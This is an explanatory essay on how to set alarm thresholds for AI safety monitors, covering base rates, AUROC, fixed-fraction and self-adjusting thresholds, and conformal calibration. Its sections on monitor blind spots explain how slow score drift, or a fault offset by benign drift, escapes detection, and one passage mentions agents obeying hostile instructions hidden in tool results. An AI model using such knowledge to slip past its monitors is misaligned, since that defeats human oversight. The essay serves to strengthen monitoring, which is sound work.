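# Setting alarm thresholds for AI safety monitors: fixed alarm budgets and calibrated detection

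## What an alarm rate can mean

A safety monitor scores what an AI model does and raises an alarm when a score passes a set threshold. It may read the model's finished outputs, its written reasoning, its actions through software tools, or its activations (the numbers its layers compute while producing an answer). Companies run monitors because training does not reliably remove harmful behaviour and nobody can read everything a widely used model produces.

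Monitors compute the score in different ways. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use the probability of "safe" that a second model assigns to a reply as it is generated, and raise an alarm the first time this probability drops below a cut-off. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, study agents, meaning models that work through a task in many steps with tools. They have a language model rate the steps for suspicion on a scale from 1 to 10, and average several ratings. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, record an agent's activations at each step instead of having a model judge them. They measure how far each step's activations lie from the average over successful runs, and score the whole run by the step farthest from that average.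 Other monitors use a probe, a small classifier that reads activations. Schirmer's probability falls as danger rises while the other scores rise, but flipping its sign lets a higher score mean more suspicion for every monitor.

Someone has to choose a threshold, the score past which a monitor flags an item. A flag then stops the reply, triggers a stronger checker or sends the transcript (the record of one conversation or agent run) to a person for review. The meaning of the alarm rate depends on how the threshold was chosen. If a lab reports that its monitor flagged 1% of last week's transcripts, that figure may reflect the model's behaviour, or only how many transcripts the lab has enough reviewers to read.

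### Counting true and false flags

Suppose a monitor scores 100,000 transcripts and 100 of them contain misbehaviour. It flags 80 of those 100, and also 1% of the rest.

| | Misbehaving | Benign | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (true flags) | 999 (false flags) | 1,079 |
| Not flagged | 20 (misses) | 98,901 | 98,921 |
| All | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all transcripts that misbehave, here 0.1%. The flag rate is the share of all transcripts that get a flag, here 1,079 in 100,000, or about 1.1%. The false positive rate, or false alarm rate, is the share of benign transcripts that get a flag, here 999 of 99,900, or 1%. Power, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of misbehaving transcripts that get a flag, here 80%. Some benchmarks, including *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), instead report the miss rate, the share of misbehaving transcripts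 that don't get a flag, here 20%.

Precision runs along the top row. It is the share of flagged transcripts that truly misbehave, and here it is 80 of 1,079, about 7%. So a false positive rate of 1% does not mean that 1% of the flags are false; in this table 93% of them are. The false discovery rate is the long-run version of that 93%: take the share of flags that are false in each batch, count it as zero when a batch has no flags, and average over batches. (Some procedures limit this average directly.)

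Moving from the columns to the row brings in the base rate. Write π for the base rate, P for power and F for the false positive rate. Then

precision = πP / (πP + (1 − π)F).

When π is tiny, the benign term dominates the denominator. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works through an example from computer security. A small site logs a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, so π is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusive record needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, about 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would react to them by that point.

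The same calculation applies to language models. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting misconduct from an agent's early steps, gives the example of a detector with 90% power and a 10% false positive rate. If 8 of 100 user queries are malicious, the detector flags about 7 of them and about 9 of the other 92, so its precision is 44%. The 8% figure is an estimate for malicious users, which the paper uses as the closest stand-in for misbehaving models. If models misbehave less often than users do, precision is lower.

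Precision measured on a test set is therefore close to meaningless for deployment. One part of the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues holds 582 harmful traces and 583 benign ones. On such an even mix, the monitor in the table above would have a precision of almost 99%, with the same power and false positive rate that gave 7%. Pramod and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting power at a false positive rate below 10%, since neither number depends on the mix.

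Every rate also needs an alarm unit, which is what alarms are counted against, such as a token, a tool call, a transcript, or a whole task. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the arithmetic. If a harmless task offers ten chances for an alarm, each with a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm on the task is 40% when the chances are independent, and anywhere from 5% to 50% when they are not. Authors often leave out the unit, so "a 5% false alarm rate" can describe either a tolerable monitor or one that interrupts nearly half of harmless tasks.

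### Good ranking does not supply a threshold

Researchers usually summarise a monitor by its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which involves none of these rates. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen misbehaving item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. A monitor that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

AUROC depends only on how scores rank against each other, not on where they fall relative to a threshold. Adding the same amount to every score leaves AUROC unchanged but can push any number of benign items across a fixed threshold.

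In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then updated the underlying language model without changing the probe or threshold. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across all 18 main comparisons.

A second problem is that AUROC doesn't show at which review budgets a monitor performs well. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) show that for a given error rate, AUROC amounts to recall averaged over every possible review budget, so performance when people review 80% of items counts as much as when they review 5%. They compared two scores for spotting a model's wrong answers to school mathematics problems. In one setting, the AUROC comparison did not establish a difference between the scores, but when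 only 5% of answers could be reviewed, one score caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors than the other.

Gao found a starker case with a monitor for agents that read hostile instructions hidden in tool results. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold Gao had fixed beforehand for a 5% false alarm budget, it flagged none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the hostile instruction. Gao acknowledges that the sample is smaller than the required minimum of 40. The AUROC is also based on single attempts, while each of the 38 cases is a group of up to ten attempts at the same task, so the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. Still, someone choosing a monitor by AUROC would not have known that this one could miss every such case at that threshold.

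### Three rules for placing the cut-off

**Fixed-fraction flagging** flags a set percentage of each batch, taking the highest-scoring items whatever their scores are. Gulati and Wunder describe it as a problem of capacity, in which reviewers can look at only M of N answers and so are given the M most suspicious. Only the order of the scores matters. Doubling every score, or squaring them if they are all positive, leaves the same items at the top, so the scores need no calibration. The rule does need a way to break ties, and Gulati and Wunder choose at random among items tied at the cut-off.

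Tied scores can move the actual alarm rate far from its target. Korolev (2026), in *Population-Calibrated Graph Screening at 835-Million-Address Scale*, describes a commercial system that screens blockchain addresses for financial crime and sets its thresholds at percentiles of the scores of all known addresses. On one blockchain, a target of 1 in 10,000 should have flagged about 13,141 addresses, but the system flagged only 281 because so many addresses had identical scores near the cut-off.

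Korolev also distinguishes an alert rate from a false positive rate, a distinction that would be useful in AI monitoring. Setting a threshold at a percentile of a whole population fixes the alert rate, which Korolev calls a "screening budget". This should not be called a false positive rate, because the population contains an unknown number of real criminals and nobody can tell what share of the flagged addresses is innocent.

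**A frozen threshold** is a cut-off that is set once on reference data and then left unchanged. In the version most relevant here, the deployer scores items known to be harmless and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed. Naagarajan and Streif do this with agent runs that turned out to be successful, and allow the monitor to flag 10% of them. Schirmer and colleagues use held-out examples with safety labels and add a small correction for sample size. This correction, a form of conformal calibration, turns the target into a guarantee under stated assumptions.

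The 1% false-alarm rate is measured on the reference data, and it holds for new traffic only while new benign items score the way the old ones did. Gao's thresholds for the hostile-instruction test were meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate, but the two main monitors that used activations had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases.

**A self-adjusting threshold** moves after every item so that the flag rate stays near a target. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, studies the standard update:

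new threshold = old threshold + η × (alarm − α).

"Alarm" is 1 if the latest item was flagged and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate, and η sets the step size. With a target of 1%, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.99η and each item without an alarm lowers it by 0.01η, so 99 such items offset one alarm. The threshold can only stay around a level where one item in a hundred triggers an alarm. The formula does not refer to what the items contain. Atarmla calls the resulting guarantee a property of the update rule, "not of the world", though a sudden change in the scores does produce extra alarms until the threshold adjusts.

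### The same transcripts under each rule

Go back to the 100,000 transcripts and let the number of bad ones vary. One deployer flags the top 1%. Another uses a frozen threshold with a 1% false positive rate and 80% power, and gets the following on average:

| Misbehaving transcripts | Flags, top 1% | Flags, frozen threshold | True flags, frozen threshold | Precision, frozen threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
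| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 1,000 | about 1,079 | 80 | about 7% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 1,790 | 800 | about 45% |

The top-1% column has the same value in every row, so a deployer who sees only the number of flags cannot tell a week with no bad transcripts from one in which 1% were bad. A self-adjusting threshold with a 1% target would also flag about 1,000 transcripts in each row, if it had time to settle.

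Fixed-fraction flagging keeps the number of flagged transcripts constant, but the mix of benign and bad transcripts among them changes as misbehaviour becomes more common. Suppose that benign and misbehaving scores follow bell curves of equal width, spaced so that the frozen threshold catches 80% of bad transcripts. With 100 bad transcripts, about 79 land in the top 1,000. With 1,000 bad transcripts, about 670 do, and the other 330 go unflagged because the cut-off has risen to keep the total down. The frozen threshold would have missed 200. In this second case, the fixed fraction has higher precision than the frozen threshold (67% against 45%) but misses more misbehaviour, just when there is more of it. Its false positive rate also falls to about a third of 1%, though the only number in the deployer's settings is still "1%".

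The frozen threshold's count does respond to misbehaviour, but in the middle row it rises by only 8%, from 1,000 flags to 1,079. If transcripts trip the threshold independently, chance alone moves the count by about 30 in a typical week, so a rise of 79 is no more than noticeable. Worse, a perfectly behaved model would give the same count if the true false positive rate were 1.08% instead of 1%. After the worst update that Shire and Kim tested, there would be about 15,000 flags with no misbehaviour at all. The deployer can learn about misbehaviour from the count only to the extent that they know the false positive rate for the model now running.

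### Two budgets, and what counts as detection

An alarm budget is a limit on alarms that a deployer sets before seeing the monitor's scores. Authors use the phrase for two different limits, which causes a good deal of confusion.

Flagging a fixed fraction of cases sets a budget for the total number of alerts. *Detecting bus delays and service anomalies in Niterói* (2026) gives an example from outside AI. Its system flags the most unusual 5% of 22,605 bus trips because this comes to roughly 57 alerts per service day, which an operator can look through. The researchers had no ground truth for checking whether 5% of trips were really abnormal, and they call the figure an inspection budget.

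A frozen threshold with a set false positive rate also has a budget, but that budget limits only false alarms. Pramod and colleagues formulate the problem as catching as much misuse as possible while flagging no more than a chosen share of benign traces. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), which tests alarms for industrial plants, also treats its budget as a ceiling on a rate. Its detectors decide once every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day, so a 1% ceiling would allow about 29 false alarms daily on a healthy plant. Alarms for real faults would add to that number. In the transcript example, the deployer has accepted about 1,000 wasted reviews, so in the bottom row the team receives 1,790 transcripts when it may have time to review only 1,000.

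The right alarm budget depends on what a flag does. If a flag cuts off the reply to a user, false alarms disrupt harmless users, so the natural limit is a cap on the false positive rate. If it sends a transcript to a human reviewer, the limit is the reviewer's time. A deployer can respect both limits by counting every transcript that passes a frozen threshold, so that the count stays comparable over time, and sending reviewers only the thousand with the highest scores.

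"Detection" is a stronger word than "flagging", and it makes sense to reserve it for monitors that meet three conditions. First, the monitor must have an explicit benign reference that shows how many flags a well-behaved model would cause. Second, the number of flags must rise and fall with the rate of misbehaviour. Third, the monitor's power must have been measured on examples of the misbehaviour in question.

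The last condition is the easiest to skip. A monitor that flags 1% of transcripts at random has a 1% false positive rate, and its flag count will stay at 1,000 however much misbehaviour there is. Its deployer would compare this steady count with the benign reference and conclude that all was well. Only a test on known bad transcripts would expose the problem, by showing a power of 1%. Such a test covers only the kinds of misbehaviour the testers thought to include, and Pramod and colleagues warn that benchmark results probably overstate safety because real adversaries can come up with something new.

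By this standard, the alarm rate detects nothing under either fixed-fraction flagging or a self-adjusting threshold that has settled. The top 1% is still useful as a reading list. A reviewer who reads the thousand transcripts and confirms 670 of them learns a great deal, and one who confirms none also learns something if the monitor's power is known. But they learn this from the reviewer's verdicts, and the deployer has to pay for a thousand readings to get them.

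## Theory: what fixed and self-adjusting alarm rates can reveal

### The case for a budget

The best argument for fixing in advance how many transcripts people will read is that reading a thousand a week is a lot of work. AI companies already depend on such reading to oversee the agents they use internally. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the usual arrangement, in which a monitor model reads transcripts after the agent has acted and flags the suspicious ones, and people then decide what to do about them. GovAI notes that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag staged attacks, but not how many of those transcripts reach a person, since later filters can discard them. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, compare this with computer security, where analysts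 face thousands of alerts a day and 71% of the staff in security operations centres suffer burnout. If a monitor flags more transcripts than people can read, some have to be dropped, and it is better to drop the least suspicious than whichever arrive last.

A transcript's likelihood ratio is the probability of what the monitor observes if the transcript contains misbehavior, divided by the probability of the same observation if the transcript is benign. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), no rule with the same false positive rate has more power than one that flags the transcripts with the highest likelihood ratios.

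To see why, suppose a rule flags one group of observations with a likelihood ratio of 5 but not another with a ratio of 20, and each group covers 0.1% of benign transcripts. The flagged group then covers 0.5% of misbehaving transcripts and the unflagged group covers 2%. Swapping the two adds no false alarms and raises power by 1.5 percentage points. Any rule other than a cut-off on the likelihood ratio can be improved by such a swap. Ranking by likelihood ratio is also best for a budget on total flags, because at any base rate a higher ratio means a higher chance that the transcript is bad.

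The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Neyman-Pearson lemma* states the result for a simple hypothesis against a simple alternative, which here means one fully specified distribution for benign behaviour and one for misbehaviour. Deployers can estimate the first from ordinary traffic, but they cannot fully specify the second, because misbehaviour comes in many kinds, some of which nobody has seen. The best ranking for catching sabotage may be a poor one for catching deception. The lemma's guarantee applies to a monitor's score only if the score ranks items in the same order as the likelihood ratio would.

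A fixed review budget limits how many errors reviewers can catch, even if the ranking is perfect. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Is Not Review Value* that if reviewers can read B answers and a larger number, W, are wrong, at least 1 − B/W of the wrong answers go unread. Their benchmark has 720 answers, half of them wrong, and a budget of 144, so at least 60% of the wrong answers must go unread. Ranking by estimated wrongness left 60.5% unread, close to that minimum. A second ranking, which also considered how serious each error was and how easily a reviewer could correct it, left 60% unread but gave reviewers about 102 errors that could be fixed with the available evidence, compared with 43 under the first ranking. This suggests that the most suspicious items are not always the best use of a reviewer's time, although no human reviewers took part and Park and colleagues assigned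 ease of correction by type of error.

### Why a fixed fraction cannot report trouble

Likelihood ratios also show why a fixed-fraction alarm rate is not evidence about the model's behavior. The alarm count is the same however the model behaves, so its likelihood ratio is always 1. A test based on this count can do no better than a coin flip that ignores the data, and a year of weekly counts is no more informative than a single one.

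Knowing which transcripts were flagged adds little more information, because the selection depends only on how they rank against each other. As misbehaviour spreads, so does the gap in coverage: Park and colleagues describe a floor on the share of misbehaving transcripts that go unread, and that floor rises. A budget of 1,000 could in principle cover all the misbehaving transcripts if there were 1,000 of them. If there were 5,000, at least 80% would go unread, and the dashboard would still show an alarm rate of 1%.

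A deployer who keeps the raw scores can do better than this, up to a point. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that if the link between inputs and outcomes changes in a risk decision system while the distribution of inputs stays the same, no statistic computed from the inputs can detect the change. The equivalent for a safety monitor is a model whose misbehaviour gets the same scores as its ordinary work. No threshold rule helps in that case, so the deployer needs a better score.

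### Excess alarms equal the threshold's movement

A self-adjusting threshold looks more responsive than a fixed fraction, since it lets the number of alarms vary from day to day. Its update, again, is

q(t+1) = q(t) + η(e(t) − α),

where q(t) is the threshold for item t, e(t) is 1 if that item triggers an alarm and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate and η is the step size. Add up the updates over T items. Each threshold in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel:

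q(T+1) − q(1) = η × [e(1) + e(2) + … + e(T) − αT].

The bracket is the number of alarms above target. Dividing by η gives

excess alarms = (final threshold − starting threshold) / η.

If α = η = 0.01 and the threshold starts a week at 2.30 and ends it at 2.35, the monitor must have raised 5 more alarms than the target, which means 1,005 alarms if it scored 100,000 transcripts that week. This holds whatever the scores were, even if an adversary chose them. So if the threshold stays within a bounded range, the long-run alarm rate must approach α.

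The method comes from forecasting. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) gives a procedure for making prediction ranges that contain the true value a set share of the time, say 90%, even while the data change. The procedure widens the next range after a miss and narrows it slightly after a hit. Gibbs and Candès proved that the miss rate converges to its target with no assumptions about how the data arise. Their proof uses the same cancellation, plus the fact that the adjustments stay bounded, because an infinitely wide range cannot miss and the procedure then starts narrowing it again. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) applies the update directly to a score threshold, as in the formula above, and shows that the earlier method is a special case. It also proves that, for scores between −b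 and b, the gap between the actual and target rates is at most (b + η)/(ηT). With b = 5 and η = 0.01, the gap after a million items is at most about 0.05 percentage points.

This method guarantees less in monitoring than in forecasting. A forecaster eventually learns the true value, so the update can use the forecaster's actual errors. In safety monitoring, the update uses only the alarms, with no information about which were correct. The mathematics that holds a forecaster's error rate at 10% therefore holds a monitor's flag rate at 1%, but doesn't control its error rate. Atarmla calls this a false-alarm guarantee, which is accurate only if all the traffic is benign.

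Even in forecasting, the guarantee is easy to meet in a useless way. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta et al., 2022) describes a forecaster who gives a range containing every possible value 90% of the time and an empty range the other 10%. Similarly, a monitor can meet a 1% alarm target exactly by flagging every hundredth transcript without reading any of them.

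### A jump produces a fixed number of alarms

Atarmla uses the cancellation to calculate how many alarms a fault can cause. In this example, α and η are still 0.01, and benign scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Every score then rises by 2 and stays there.

If two monitors receive the same random noise but only one receives the jump, that one raises extra alarms and its threshold climbs. Each time one monitor raises an alarm that the other does not, the difference between their thresholds changes by 0.01. The alarm rates match again only when the thresholds are 2 apart, so the jump produces 2/0.01 = 200 extra alarms. The rate then returns to 1%, although the fault is still there. A fault that lasts a year therefore produces the same 200 extra alarms as one that lasts just long enough for the threshold to catch up. Atarmla proves that the total is exact when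 the jump is a whole multiple of η, and within one alarm otherwise. In simulations with α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a jump of 3 added exactly 60 alarms in each of 50 runs.

The extra alarms come early. If scores follow a bell curve, about half of the 200 arrive within the first 600 items, so a deployer who checks the alarm rate hourly may well notice. A deployer who checks only weekly totals sees 1,200 alarms one week and 1,000 again the next, and could easily conclude that the problem went away.

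If the fault does go away, the threshold is left 2 units too high. It falls by only 0.0001 after each item without an alarm, so it needs at least 20,000 items to come back down, and during that time the monitor misses things it would normally catch.

Real misbehaviour will probably affect a small share of transcripts rather than raise every score at once. In the earlier example, 1% of transcripts start to show misbehaviour, and the original threshold catches 80% of them. With the same two bell curves, the flag rate returns to 1% once the self-adjusting threshold has risen by about 0.39. By the same cancellation as before, a permanent outbreak therefore adds about 39 alarms in total. A frozen threshold would add about 790 alarms per 100,000 transcripts for as long as the outbreak lasted.

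### A drift holds the rate steady

Suppose instead that scores creep upwards by 0.00005 standard deviations per item. To keep pace, the threshold has to rise by the same amount on average. Each excess alarm raises it by 0.01, so this takes 0.005 excess alarms per item, and the alarm rate settles at 1.5%. It stays there even as the scores rise by 5 standard deviations over 100,000 items and by 50 over a million.

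In general, a drift of c per item gives an alarm rate of α + c/η. The formula holds until c reaches η(1 − α), here 0.0099 per item, which is the fastest the threshold can climb. Drift at or above that speed drives the alarm rate to 100%. Atarmla's simulated rates match the formula to four decimal places.

So the alarm rate shows how fast scores are moving, but not how far they have moved. A deployer who sees a rate of 1.5% instead of 1% has a warning, but once the drift stops, the rate returns to 1% while the threshold stays at its new level. A drift one tenth as fast gives a rate of 1.05%, which may be too close to 1% for anyone to notice.

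### Why the alarm rate looks so steady

If each item independently had a 1% chance of raising an alarm, the number of alarms in 100,000 items would typically vary by about 31. Under a self-adjusting threshold, it varies much less. The excess number of alarms over any stretch of items equals the threshold's net movement divided by η. Under stable conditions the threshold stays in a narrow band, so the typical deviation in the number of alarms stops growing once the stretch is long enough. The deviation in the alarm rate is that number divided by the stretch's length L, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/L, compared with 1/√L for independent alarms.

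Atarmla gives the standard deviation of the rate over a long stretch as approximately

(1/L) × √[α(1 − α) / (ηφ)],

where φ is the height of the score distribution's curve at the threshold. For bell-curve scores with α = η = 0.01, φ is about 0.027 and the result is 6.1/L, provided L is well above 3,750. Over 100,000 items, that means about 6 alarms either way. Across twelve simulated set-ups, the measured values were within 2.7% of the full version of the formula, which also covers shorter stretches.

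The update holds the alarm rate at 1.00% week after week by itself, so a steady rate doesn't show that the model is stable. But an analyst who knows about this steadiness can detect smaller changes, because the alarm count normally varies less than it would if alarms were coin flips. The 39 extra alarms from the outbreak are hardly more than one standard deviation on the coin-flip scale, but more than six on the correct scale, which accounts for the steadiness. Distinguishing a rate of 1.05% from 1% at three standard deviations takes about 356,000 items on the coin-flip scale and about 37,000 on the correct one. Atarmla tried both scales on 40 simulated drifts that raised the alarm rate by 1.2 percentage points. It detected all 40 with the correct scale and none with the coin-flip scale, with no false flags from either.

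These figures assume that benign scores are independent. Real transcripts cluster by user and task, so a deployer should measure the normal variation rather than take it from the formula.

### The blind-set theorem

Atarmla's most general result shows that no procedure can avoid these problems if the deployer requires it to tolerate harmless drift. Deployers have good reasons to require this, since users change their habits and companies keep training and updating the monitored model.

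In the theorem, each score is the sum of random noise, a benign drift and possibly a fault. A monitor is any procedure that can use the full history of scores to decide whether to declare a fault. It may adapt, and it may wait any length of time before deciding. The only requirement is that, for every benign drift no faster than v per item, the chance of declaring a fault when there is none is at most 1%.

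The theorem concerns faults that drift at up to 2v. Let v be 0.00005 and compare two situations:

- There is a fault. It pushes scores up by 0.0001 per item, while a benign drift happens to pull them down by 0.00005.
- There is no fault. A benign drift pushes scores up by 0.00005 per item.

Scores rise by 0.00005 per item whether or not there is a fault, with the same noise around them, so the two histories have the same probability distribution. Any procedure must therefore declare a fault equally often in both cases. It is allowed to do so at most 1% of the time when there is no fault, so it also detects a real fault at most 1% of the time. This limit still holds after a million items, when the fault has added 100 standard deviations to the scores.

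This is called a two-point proof because it needs only two situations that the data cannot tell apart. It works for any fault that equals one tolerated drift minus another. Every fault with a speed of up to 2v qualifies, because the first drift can be half of the fault and the second can be the negative of that half. No faster fault qualifies, because two drifts limited to v cannot differ by more than 2v per item. Atarmla calls the qualifying faults the blind set. The result also covers e-processes, which are tests that keep their limit on false alarms no matter when the analyst stops.

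The factor of two depends on bad luck or an adversary. In the first situation, benign drift ran against the fault and hid half of it. Without that drift, scores would have risen faster than any drift the monitor must tolerate, and the theorem would not have ruled out detection. The problem is harder to avoid for faults no faster than v, because they look like tolerated drift on their own. Atarmla accepts that this is a worst-case result and argues that certification must hold in the worst case. That seems right if an attacker can choose when to act, but for an ordinary malfunction, v is probably the more realistic limit.

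With a self-adjusting threshold, a deployer can choose v without realising it. Suppose the deployer treats any alarm rate between 0.5% and 1.5% as normal. With η = 0.01, this range accepts every drift of up to 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005 per item, which hides faults of up to 0.0001. A smaller η narrows the blind set but makes the threshold slower to settle after a harmless change.

Atarmla also cites experimental support that is weaker than it looks. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, gradually corrupted the sensor readings of simulated robots and found a sharp minimum speed below which detectors missed the drift. Atarmla attributes this to the absorption described above, but Hong's detectors all compared new data with a baseline from before the drift, so no threshold was adapting. Each run also lasted only 700 steps after the drift began, so the slowest drifts may still have been too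 small to detect when it ended. The experiments are better evidence that a frozen baseline can also miss slow changes.

### Ways round the theorem

The easiest precaution is to log the threshold along with the alarm rate. The log preserves information that weekly rates lose. A jump of 2 remains visible as a threshold 2 units higher, and the 1.5% drift appears as a line that climbs 5 units every 100,000 items. A complete alarm history would contain the same information, since the threshold's movement is the running total of excess alarms multiplied by η.

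The theorem applies fully here because the threshold is computed from the scores, so it behaves identically in the proof's two situations. The log shows that scores have changed, but someone still has to find out why. Putting a second detector behind a component that adapts doesn't help either. In *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026), an outside detector monitored a self-updating classifier for a temporary rise in errors, but the updates absorbed 98.6% of that rise.

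**A limit on the threshold's movement** reduces how much drift the monitor can tolerate. Suppose the threshold can move at most 1 unit from its starting point. A jump of 2 units then produces about 100 extra alarms while the threshold climbs to its limit, after which the monitor keeps flagging about 9% of items until someone intervenes. The theorem still applies to this monitor, but over a smaller range. If the deployer tolerates only slow drifts that stay within 1 unit of the start, the same halving argument gives a blind set of slow faults that stay within 2 units. A fault that keeps growing eventually leaves the blind set, but so does a harmless drift that exceeds the limit, and the deployer then gets many false alarms.

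**A frozen benign reference set** goes further by comparing every new score with the same old benign scores. If new items kept joining the set, those that arrived after a change would make later ones look normal, and the evidence of the change would fade. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) and *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) both describe this problem.

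*Q-TRACE* (2026) shows the trade-off in a detector for attacks on quantum key distribution, a way to share encryption keys using the physics of light. The detector uses both a moving and a fixed reference. An attack that builds up slowly enough can evade the moving reference, but the fixed one eventually catches it. However, legitimate drift in the equipment also builds up against the fixed reference, so the detector has to accept a wider range of readings as normal and becomes less able to detect attacks. A frozen set is exempt from the theorem only if the deployer is willing to treat every shift as an anomaly, which Atarmla notes is impossible when some drift is legitimate.

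A deployer who does accept alarms for every shift still has to sort harmful shifts from benign ones. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) shows that conformal test martingales, which build up evidence that new data differ from old, do not in general make this distinction. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, distinguish the two by using a model's inputs and the true outcomes as well as a stream of scores. For a model that predicts sepsis, their method can adapt to somewhat younger patients without raising an alarm, yet raise one if a new microbe makes the disease more severe in children.

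The theorem doesn't cover such methods, because it applies only to procedures that use nothing but the scores. Outcomes are harder to obtain for an AI agent than for a hospital patient, but a deployer can have people label a random sample of transcripts, or rerun the monitor on the frozen benign transcripts after every monitor update. If the scores on those frozen transcripts change, the monitor has changed, since the transcripts are the same. If they stay the same while scores on live traffic rise, either the users or the model has changed, and reviewers need to read some of the new transcripts to find out which.

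## Theory: thresholds with a guaranteed limit on false alarms

Freezing a threshold at the score exceeded by 1% of known benign transcripts sets only a rough limit on false alarms, because new benign transcripts may exceed that score more often, particularly if the known set is small. Conformal calibration corrects for this and guarantees the limit. It assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution, and the limit holds even if the monitor is poor.

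A monitor with accurate probabilities still needs this step. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a verifier, a model that estimates an agent's chance of completing its task. Suppose the verifier gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance, and both figures are right. About 1% of all runs then succeed, and half of those come from the low group. A deployer who flags every run with less than a 1% chance of success therefore flags half of the successful runs. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which studies language models as classifiers of things like phishing emails, similarly notes that the usual ways of correcting a model's probabilities improve them on average but don't guarantee a limit on the false positive rate at a given threshold.

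### Ranking a new score among benign ones

Suppose a deployer has scored n benign transcripts, the calibration set, and a new transcript gets the score s. Its conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1).

If 4 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as s, then p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. The monitor flags the transcript if p is at most α, the chosen limit. With α at 1%, it flags any transcript that scores above the tenth-highest calibration score.

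Suppose the new transcript is also benign and is ranked with the other 999. If only chance determines which of the 1,000 is the new one, it is equally likely to hold any rank from first to last. It lands in the top ten with probability 10/1,000, so the false positive rate is 1%.

Ties can only make the monitor less likely to flag, because a calibration score equal to s counts against a flag. *GridAnchor* (2026) uses these p-values to check claims that AI agents make while running an energy network. It bounds the false positive rate above by α and, if there are no ties, below by α − 1/(n + 1).

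The 1 in the numerator counts the new transcript. Without the 1, a transcript that scored higher than every calibration transcript would get a p-value of zero. With only nine calibration transcripts, that would happen to one benign transcript in ten.

The argument depends on exchangeability. A sequence is exchangeable if its joint distribution is the same in every order (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pile, though they aren't independent. Calibration transcripts from last year's users are probably not exchangeable with this year's traffic. Transcripts that the developers used to train the monitor probably aren't either, since the monitor has probably learned to give those particular transcripts low scores.

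### Errors that come in degrees

A false alarm is a yes-or-no error, but some errors are partial. A monitor might block two of the forty harmless tool calls in a session, for example. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to any loss that has a known maximum B and never increases as the monitor becomes more cautious about making that error. For blocked tool calls, this means raising the threshold. Write L₁ to Lₙ for the losses on n calibration sessions at a given threshold. The rule is to choose the lowest threshold at which

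(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new session is then at most α. The proof compares this rule with an imaginary one that also uses the new session's loss. The imaginary rule sets the lowest threshold at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α. This threshold does not depend on the order of the sessions, so the new session is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, and its expected loss is the average of their losses. The real rule uses the largest possible loss, B, in place of the unknown one, so its threshold is at least as high, and a higher threshold cannot increase the loss.

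For a yes-or-no false alarm, B is 1 and the rule gives the same threshold as the conformal p-value. Schirmer and colleagues use the rule in this form.

The rule can fail badly if the loss sometimes increases as the threshold rises. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct cases in which the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to its maximum. The share of flags that are false can increase with the threshold, since a higher threshold may remove more true flags than false ones. Limiting that share requires separate methods for false discovery rate control.

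### Unlucky calibration sets

The 1% guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the deployer might have drawn, but the deployer draws one set and uses it for months. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues gives the distribution of the long-run false positive rate for a single set, assuming independent data. With 999 benign transcripts and a 1% target, this rate follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution if no scores are tied, with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets give a rate above 1%.

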